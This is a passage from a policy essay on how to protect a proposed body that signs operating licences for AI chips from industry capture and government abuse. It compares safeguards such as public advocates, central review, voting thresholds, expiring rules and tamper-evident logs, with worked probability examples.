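In *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, a chapter in the book Carpenter and Moss edited, Daniel Schwarcz starts from the imbalance between a few organised companies and their many unorganised customers. One remedy is to pay someone to speak for the customers. Texas has an Office of Public Insurance Counsel, whose staff argue for policyholders before the state's insurance regulator. California lets outside groups recover their costs, ultimately from the insurers, if they contribute substantially to a decision on insurance prices.

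There is better evidence on how well safeguards work in utility regulation. More than 40 US states have an official advocate for electricity and gas customers. In 2014, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared pricing decisions across states and found that regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits where there was an advocate.

States that wanted lower prices may simply have been more likely to appoint an advocate. Holburn's earlier study with Richard Vanden Bergh treated creating these offices as a political choice by legislators. Lower profits can also harm customers in the long run, because a utility that earns too little may put off maintenance.

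It is less clear whom an advocate before a key-holding body would represent. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but people whom smuggled chips might harm want refusals and start-ups want quick approvals, so one official could not represent both groups well.

### Review by a central office

Since 1981, American agencies have had to send important proposed rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks whether the benefits justify the costs. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?*, argue that this review can also protect against industry influence. OIRA reviews rules of every kind, so a single industry should find it harder to win over than its own regulator. OIRA's directors have tended to come from universities rather than interest groups, and cost-benefit analysis requires agencies to justify their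 rules with evidence that others can check.

Barkow cites a GAO study in which OIRA's review led to significant changes to rules in eight of 12 cases, but she thinks such changes are likely to make capture worse. She relies partly on earlier work by Bagley and Revesz himself, who argued that companies have as much reason to lobby OIRA as to lobby an agency, and can do so with less publicity. They also found that presidents pay most attention to groups that can help them win elections. Steinzor (2012) would end OIRA's review of individual rules. Wendy Wagner, who has also written about information capture in overloaded regulators, argues in *A Place for Agency Expertise* that secretive central review leaves rules more open to capture.

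Even defenders of central review acknowledge that OIRA mostly examines rules that agencies propose, while corrosive capture often consists of inaction. OIRA can send an agency a letter urging it to act, but according to Barkow it sent only 14 between 2001 and 2006. In *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, Livermore and Revesz propose that OIRA should also review petitions for new rules that agencies have refused or left unanswered. Then someone could have petitioned BIS years ago to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and BIS would have had to explain to OIRA why it had not acted. The rule that the Treasury eventually helped force through shows that pressure from the centre can sometimes make a reluctant regulator stricter.

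Neither side has much direct evidence. Researchers would need to compare decisions by agencies subject to OIRA review with decisions by exempt agencies, but until recently most exempt agencies were independent commissions, which differed in many other ways. In February 2025 President Trump ordered most of these commissions to submit their rules to OIRA too.

### Why formal independence is not enough

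American lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president cannot dismiss its leaders without good cause. Such agencies also tend to be led by several members instead of one head and, until 2025, tended to be exempt from OIRA's review. Barkow argues that these features may be necessary to protect an agency from one-sided pressure but are not sufficient. Presidents choose people who already agree with them, so they seldom need to dismiss anyone. Since the 1920s, a new president has typically secured a majority on these commissions within 13 or 14 months, though it took Bill Clinton and George W. Bush about 20.

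Having several members still helps a little. If the law reserves some seats for the opposition party, a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent, which Barkow compares to a fire alarm for Congress and the public. Ishiwatari's vote in Japan worked this way. It did not stop the change to the reactor limit, but newspapers around the world reported it.

Barkow gives more weight to other parts of an agency's design.

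Yearly budgets leave an agency open to pressure through Congress, as happened to the Federal Trade Commission in 1980. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had legal independence and could send its budget request straight to Congress, but its budget still went decades without a real increase. Industry fees avoid this problem but create another if companies can choose their regulator, as American savings banks could.

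Laws can require a regulator's leaders to have relevant expertise, which leaves a president fewer loyalists to choose from. They can also restrict the jobs those leaders take afterward. Barkow accepts that such restrictions make recruitment harder and suggests higher pay to offset this.

**Data and a public voice.** An agency can make the public care about a problem by collecting and publishing its own data. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review one another's work, adds two related safeguards from one scholar's list, an agency's power to testify before Congress and its power to represent itself in court.

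Other regulators and state governments can act when the main agency does not. In the early 2000s New York's attorney general prosecuted abuses in the investment industry that the SEC had known about but not pursued. But Barkow warns that when several agencies share a job, each may leave it to the others, so the law should make one of them primarily responsible. Protecting an agency from capture also does little good if a less protected agency can veto its decisions.

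Barkow relies mainly on examples and did not measure how much each feature matters. Her argument also applies only where organised pressure comes from one side. That would be the case for licence length, but not for a standard that favoured Nvidia's chips.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, had several of the features Barkow recommended, including funding from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly budgets. By its own count, it won more than $20 billion for consumers. In February 2025 the Trump administration told the bureau's staff to stop nearly all their work, and that July Congress cut the maximum funding the bureau could request by almost half. Banks had campaigned against the bureau for years, but many Republican politicians had opposed it from the start, so it is hard to tell how much the industry influenced these decisions. The bureau's design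 had protected it from yearly pressure on its budget, but not from a president and a Congress who agreed that it should do less.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost its formal independence in practice the same year. President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the case continued. One of them, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026) that weakening the commission's independence endangers the public. He has a personal stake in the question, but Barkow would agree that losing formal protection makes capture easier. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the conservative think tank AEI, suggests compensating with clearer laws, more disclosure, and rules that nobody can change for a fixed period. Such rules could suit chip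 licences. If Congress barred changes to the maximum licence length for five years, a chipmaker would gain nothing by lobbying a new head of the body to extend it before then.

### Safeguards when decisions are secret

Several of these safeguards depend on disclosure, but a key-holding body would decide many cases on classified intelligence and companies' trade secrets. Outsiders cannot learn of a problem from a dissent they are not allowed to read, and an advocate cannot argue about evidence she is not allowed to see.

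The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may monitor suspected foreign agents, and it normally hears only the government's side. In 2015 Congress required it to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds that inappropriate. These lawyers take part in few cases, and rarely in routine applications.

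The most useful check on the court's cases so far came from the Justice Department's inspector general, who in 2019 found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges had approved all four applications. They had relied on what the FBI told them, as a licensing officer would rely on a cloud company's account of its customers, whereas the inspector general could read the FBI's own files. He reported two years after the surveillance ended, and he took up the matter only because it had become a national political dispute.

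It is easier to remove an inspector general than to change an agency's structure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

The table rates the evidence that each safeguard reduces industry influence, which is a stricter question than whether the regulator improved.

| Safeguard | Where tried | Result | Strength of evidence | Would it carry over to a body that decides in secret? |
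|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating promotion from regulation by law | US nuclear power, 1974; Japan, 2012 | Both separations survive. Japan's regulator made costly decisions against companies, but later gave up control of the 60-year limit. | Moderate | Yes. It does not depend on publicity. |
| Separating them by a minister's order | US offshore drilling, 2010 | Another minister reversed most of it in 2026. | Weak on influence, strong on fragility | Yes, but a later government could undo it just as quietly. |
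| Ban on returning to the promoting ministry | Japan, 2012 | Still in force, but does not cover people arriving from the ministry or on loan from industry. | Weak | Yes, if someone checks staff records. |
| Cooling-off periods | US state utility commissions | Industrial electricity prices were lower for about four years. | Moderate | Yes, though secret work makes favours harder to spot. |
| Limits on inspectors whom the company employs | US aircraft, after the 737 MAX crashes | Pressure on these employees continued, but the regulator caught some of it. | Weak | Partly. Faulty chips would not cause public crashes that prompt an inquiry. |
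| Member states electing a new leader | International Seabed Authority, 2024 | The leader changed, but the rules for approving applications did not. | Weak | Partly. Governments would need to see the decisions they were judging. |
| Funded public advocate | US insurance and utility regulation | Utilities were allowed lower profits in states with an advocate. | Moderate | Only with a security clearance and access to the files. |
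| Review by a central office | The White House, since 1981 | Many rules changed, but scholars dispute whether capture fell or rose. | Weak | Yes for general rules, but it would be too slow for weekly licences. |
| Several members who can dissent | US commissions; Japan's nuclear regulator | Disagreements became public, though the majority still prevailed. | Weak | Partly. A dissent could go to a congressional committee in classified form. |
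| Inspector general | US offshore drilling, nuclear power and surveillance | Found serious failures, mostly after the harm. | Moderate for detection, weak for prevention | Yes. Access to secret files is part of the job. |
| Funding outside the yearly budget | US bank and consumer finance regulators | Failed where banks could switch regulator. Congress later cut the consumer bureau's limit. | Moderate | Yes. |
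| A second enforcer with its own powers | New York's attorney general and the SEC | Acted on abuses that the main regulator had left alone. | Moderate | Poorly, unless the second enforcer can see the same intelligence. |

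## How could safeguards be built into a key-holding body, and at what cost?

Most safeguards that governments have tried depend on officials obeying the law. A key-holding body could instead build some safeguards into the signing process, so that a chip would reject any licence that violated them.

### Forcing a decision and blocking one

Suppose the body has n members, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least k of them have signed it. Cryptographers can arrange this with a threshold signature, in which each member holds a share of the private key and any k shares together produce one valid signature. A firm that sways c members can force a decision if

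c ≥ k.

It can block a decision if the remaining members are too few to reach the threshold. That happens when n − c is less than k, or

c ≥ n − k + 1.

| Threshold | Members needed to force a decision | Members needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

If any k of a body's n members can act, it takes k members to force a decision and n − k + 1 to block one. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k makes a decision harder to force but easier to block. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the blocking share as n − k, which is one member too few. At 7 of 9, two objectors leave seven members who can still act, so blocking takes three.

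Suppose each of nine members has a 20 per cent chance of siding with a chipmaker. If decisions require five votes, the chipmaker has about a 2 per cent chance of winning enough members to force a decision, and the same chance of winning enough to block one. If decisions require seven votes, its chance of forcing one falls to 0.03 per cent, but its chance of blocking one rises to 26 per cent. These figures assume that members choose sides independently, so three members paid by the same company may count as only one independent member.

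Votes can protect only a small share of decisions. If the body received 10,000 applications a year and every member spent 15 minutes reading each one, each member would need 2,500 hours, well over a full-time job. If members voted on only the 500 most contested cases and spent two hours on each, each member would need 1,000 hours, and staff would decide the rest. A firm could then win a favour without swaying any member, by keeping its application off the contested list.

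### What happens when the members disagree

When a vote is blocked, the default determines what happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chip itself must stop or slow down when its licence runs out, because its owner could block any order to stop. The body could still choose its own default, for example by having staff renew every licence unless the members object.

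When a decision needs 7 of 9 members, any three can block it. If licences lapse unless the members renew them, three members could idle a developer's data centre by declining to sign. That would benefit the developer's competitors and any government that wanted something from the developer. If staff renew licences until the members vote to revoke them, three members could block revocation and keep a smuggler's customer running for years.

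No single threshold deals with both dangers, so the body needs several. These are illustrative numbers for a body of nine.

| Decision | If the vote fails | Threshold | Members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new customer | No licence | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| Renew a customer in good standing | The licence runs out | 3 of 9 | 7 |
| Renew a customer after an inspector reports missing chips | The licence runs out | 7 of 9 | 3 |
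| Tighten a rule | The old rule stays | 5 of 9 | 5 |
| Loosen a rule | The old rule stays | 7 of 9 | 3 |

A new customer has no chips running yet, so a wrong refusal delays it and loses it sales. Stopping a data centre in the middle of a training run does far more harm, so routine renewals need only three signatures. A rival that wanted to shut the data centre down would have to persuade seven members not to sign. Once an inspector has reported missing chips, the customer needs seven signatures. Some Blu-ray licensing rules are similar in that one member of the licensing body can stop the others from quietly dismissing a complaint.

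The inspectors would then become the obvious target for influence, because they could do a favour by not filing a report. The nine members should therefore not control the inspectors' jobs or budgets.

Requiring fewer votes to tighten rules than to loosen them also has a weakness. A security standard that only Nvidia's chips could meet would count as a tighter rule, so Nvidia would need support from only five members, instead of seven, to shut out AMD. A competition authority could review any rule that AMD or another rival challenged as anticompetitive.

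### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie propose a different scheme for rules that several governments set together. A small group of governments, which they call approvers, must all sign a rule change before chips will accept it. Each update expires after a limited time, perhaps three months, and a chip then locks until its owner installs a newer update. This would force owners to keep up with the rules, but a single approver could lock every chip in the world by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

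The share of approvers needed for an extension matters. If one approver could extend the old rules alone, it might agree to stricter ones in public and secretly keep the old ones in its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could threaten to let the authorisation for the third's chips run out. In an industry consortium, two large cloud companies could do this to a smaller one.

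Aarne and Petrie suggest preventing secret extensions by keeping each approver's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, though they leave the details to further research. The same device could number chip licences. If an auditor found licences 4,071 and 4,073 in the records but not 4,072, someone would have to explain the gap.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This protects users from abusive future rules, but they accept that it would often be unreasonable because governments may need to respond to new risks. A ratchet would be a particularly bad choice for a body that industry might capture, since a firm would have to win each concession only once.

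### Who should do which part of the work

The key-holding body's six tasks should not all belong to the same office.

Each member should generate its own share of the licence-signing key, so that nobody ever holds the whole key. The chipmaker would still build the matching public key into its firmware, and could remove it. In the flexHEG design, the approvers' public keys go into a separate security processor during assembly, and that processor accepts only firmware the approvers have signed. The chipmaker therefore could not drop the licence check on its own. Existing chips such as the H100 would still depend on Nvidia's key.

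The legislature should set the longest permitted licence and rank the body's aims, and the body's members should write the detailed rules. Licensing officers would judge applications, and the body could assign these at random. A different officer should decide each renewal, because the one who first approved the customer would have to admit a mistake to refuse the renewal. The signing staff would check only that an application had the required approvals. Inspectors would have their own budget and report to both the legislature and the members.

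Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of swaying any one office. If a single office handles everything, the firm has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining a licence it should not have. If three independent offices must all agree, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. But if any of the three can stall a case against the firm, the firm has a 27 per cent chance of swaying at least one of them. An office that delays an enforcement case past a fixed deadline should therefore have to pass it to the members.

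Dividing control among several parties also takes time and staff, and some of the technology is missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, found no prototype of cryptographic control shared among several parties. Nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, manage their keys or deal with a signatory that stops responding. Ansari also cites an estimate that, after firms developed chips that meter their own use, it would take another four years to get enough of them into use.

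### Public records and outside challenge

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that every licence and enforcement action be recorded in a tamper-evident log that independent auditors can inspect. Each entry in such a log usually contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

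A chip could reject any licence that lacked a signed receipt from the log, much as Google's Chrome browser rejects most website certificates that lack proof of logging. If a separate organisation kept the log, it could also enforce the higher signature threshold for suspect customers by refusing to record renewals with too few signatures. The chip could not enforce that threshold itself because it would have no access to inspectors' reports.

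Each public entry could list the customer, the country, the number of chips, the length of the licence and the rule that justified it. Outsiders could then see whether the body had kept renewing a customer's licences after an adverse report, though they could not tell whether the customer was a smuggler's front company. The body should also publish its reasons for unusual decisions, so that critics can compare those reasons with the rule and with earlier cases. The drawback is that smugglers would learn which answers to avoid.

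Gomes also wants every mandate to expire unless renewed, so that governments have to reconsider old powers. But expiry dates on restrictions can make industry influence more harmful. If renewal took seven of nine votes, three members could end a restriction by withholding theirs. The body could instead put expiry dates on exemptions and grace periods, and require a public review of restrictions every few years.

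In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's licensing decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies in court, so a refused exporter mostly has to appeal to BIS itself. An operating licence would need a faster and more independent appeal, because the chips might stop before BIS replied. The key-holding body could issue one short licence to keep them running until an outside panel ruled, unless there was strong evidence of smuggling.

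A company that is refused a licence has a strong reason to appeal, but normally nobody would appeal against a licence that the body should not have granted. Gomes proposes giving civil society groups formal seats in the oversight system, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent reviewer. A publicly funded advocate, like those who represent electricity customers, could do the same work with less risk of running out of money.

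Whistleblowers could expose favours that left no record. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations to BIS a share of the resulting fines. That might encourage a warehouse manager to report missing chips, but it would do little for a licensing officer whose supervisor had told her to stop asking about a customer, because there might be no fine to share. She would need protection from dismissal and a way to report to an inspector general or a congressional committee. If the body were a private consortium, its founders would have to write those protections into its contracts, because the main whistleblower law for federal employees would not cover its staff.

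Secrecy most weakens the safeguards that depend on outside scrutiny. A public log could reveal where a developer was building its next data centre, so some entries would have to appear months late. For a classified case, the body could publish only a hash of the file. A cleared inspector could later check the file against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasons, but the public would not learn what they were. Appeals are weaker because a company cannot rebut intelligence it is not allowed to read, and a whistleblower who gives classified evidence to a newspaper may commit a crime. Secrecy does much less damage to voting thresholds, separate offices and deadlines, which work even if outsiders cannot read the files.

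### Distance from industry and dependence on government

A body could reduce industry's influence by giving firms no seats and taking none of their money. It would then depend more on a government for its members, budget and intelligence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes the usual case for this arrangement, that governments are more likely than companies to pursue safety without commercial pressure. It also warns that governments could use carelessly designed mechanisms for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity.

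The danger of a government using licences as leverage is greater with operating licences than with export licences. In 2025 the Trump administration gave Nvidia export licences in return for a promised share of its revenue. A government that also controlled the licence-signing key could bargain over chips that customers had already bought and installed. It could ask an ally for trade concessions when the ally's data centres had a week of licences left, or obstruct a developer whose chief executive had criticised the president.

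Companies could also benefit from this power. Gomes cites Vipra's warning that a state favouring certain corporations could use hardware controls to shut down ordinary commercial activity. A chipmaker close to the president would not need to sway the body's members if the president could do so on its behalf.

A mixed membership might prevent any one group from dominating. Suppose governments, firms and independent experts each hold three of nine seats. If decisions need five votes, no group can pass or block one alone, but any two groups together can do both. If decisions need seven votes, any group can block one alone, including the firms. The simple majority therefore works better, provided that the experts are independent. If governments appoint the experts, governments effectively hold six seats.

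Congressional review of licences would give Congress a check on a president who misused the keys. The main reason to be careful about it is that it would give more politicians the chance to ask for favours in return for an approval.

### Keys shared among states

Several researchers propose dividing the keys among governments to guard against state coercion. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, called for chip rules that are set through a multilateral process and that no single player has the technical means to break. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement among the states that produce advanced chips, under which starting a frontier training run could require several parties' signatures. Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe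 a simpler scheme in which a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, grants or denies each renewal. A central authority would act faster, but firms would have only one organisation to win over.

Aarne and Petrie make the most detailed case for sharing control. If every major state must sign a rule change, none can rewrite the rules to suit itself, and a new rule requires agreement about the risk. A state that has fallen behind in AI would keep a say in how others use the technology, which might make it less tempted to use its military strength while it still can. Any state that wanted to abandon the rules would first have to make new chips without the mechanism, which would give others time to react.

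Aarne and Petrie treat licences for individual chips differently from general rules because a licence lets an authority single out a particular user. To limit that power, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for a licence. A user's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign.

That arrangement protects users from coercion but would make corrosive capture easier. With five states and a threshold of one, a chipmaker would have to influence only the most lenient government, because its customers could all apply there, as American savings banks once moved to the most lenient supervisor. With a threshold of five, the strictest state would decide, but any state could switch off another's data centres. With a threshold of three, a firm would have to win over three governments to protect a smuggler, and three governments would have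 to agree before they could coerce anyone. This seems the best compromise, though three governments could still combine against the other two. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

Sharing keys among states would not necessarily prevent firms from gaining influence over the body. Aarne and Petrie note that a few multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own. Requiring unanimity for rule changes would also let the most risk-tolerant government limit how strict the rules could become, so a chipmaker could focus its lobbying on that government.

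If a key-holding body had less discretion, everyone would have less to lobby it for. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, in which a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is close enough to an authorised server. Whoever runs the servers can choose the permitted places but cannot single out a customer within them. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a baseline, a set of small-scale computations that a chip would always allow, even after its licence expired. A baseline would limit what an issuer could threaten, but they think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

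### The case against having keys at all

Nvidia objects to any built-in function that lets an outsider disable a chip, however carefully its designers distribute the keys. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and companies are legally expected to fix weaknesses rather than create them. In Nvidia's view, a disabling function would be a flaw that owners could not remove from processors that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

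Nvidia's examples of scanners and radar are a weak argument against a scheme that covers only specialised AI chips in data centres. Threshold signatures also remove some of the single points of failure that Nvidia warns about, since a thief would have to steal several shares of the key. But Nvidia is right that the scheme would add a risk. Every chip would contain the same licence check, so one mistake in it could stop hundreds of thousands of chips at once, whatever voting rule the key holders used.

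According to Gomes, Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate computing power, argues that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch because they would not want to depend on whoever controlled it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly over concerns about American control through its software. If customers bought chips from other suppliers, the body would have fewer chips to control and the United States would lose sales. Sharing the keys might reassure some of these customers, but they would have to trust that the design worked as its makers claimed.

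CSIS would focus on enforcement, with more BIS staff, better intelligence and tighter rules for cloud companies. It also recommends an independent technical review led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology before the government requires any mechanism in chips, so that officials do not have to rely on vendors' assurances. Such a review would also help supporters of the keys.

The objection most relevant to capture is that nobody should create a body that industry is likely to capture. Supporters can argue that a captured issuer would be worse than an ineffective one, because it could switch off start-ups' chips on behalf of large developers, give smugglers' customers official approval, and convince Congress that the problem was under control. Nolan McCarty's model, in which a legislature may do better not to regulate a subject its agency barely understands, gives this view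 some theoretical support.

The distinction between weak and strong capture is part of the answer. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, licensing was still worth $50 million a year despite weak capture.

That sum leaves out abuse by a government, which may be rare but very costly. If D is the damage from a serious abuse and q the chance of one in any year, Moss and Carpenter's test becomes

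B − K − C − qD > η.

Suppose D is $5 billion, perhaps because a government shuts down an ally's data centres during a dispute. Suppose also that any net benefit would justify the scheme. If q is 0.5 per cent a year, the scheme is worth $25 million a year. At 1 per cent it is worth nothing, and at 2 per cent it loses $50 million a year. Safeguards against industry reduce C, the loss from capture, but only safeguards against the state, such as shared keys or a baseline, reduce q and D.

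Keys should also be compared with the alternatives. If location checks and inspections alone would prevent $70 million of the $100 million of harm in the example, keys would prevent only another $30 million, and the expected harm from even a 1 per cent chance of abuse would exceed that. A strongly captured issuer would be easier to replace if the legislature required every chip to leave the factory with a fallback issuer's public key installed.

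Some supporters of flexHEG accept much of this argument. Petrie and colleagues concede there would be little guarantee that whoever could set the rules would choose to limit that power. They think the best way to avoid features such as forced location reporting is probably to use the devices only for verification, and perhaps for commitments that owners choose to make, with no forced updates. Aarne and Petrie likewise think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, if it could address the risks.

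With verification alone, officials would still have to act on what the chips reported, and they might delay, as Commerce did before it put Megaspeed on the Entity List. With expiring licences, an official who wanted to protect such a company would have to keep signing its renewals, and the log would contain every signature.
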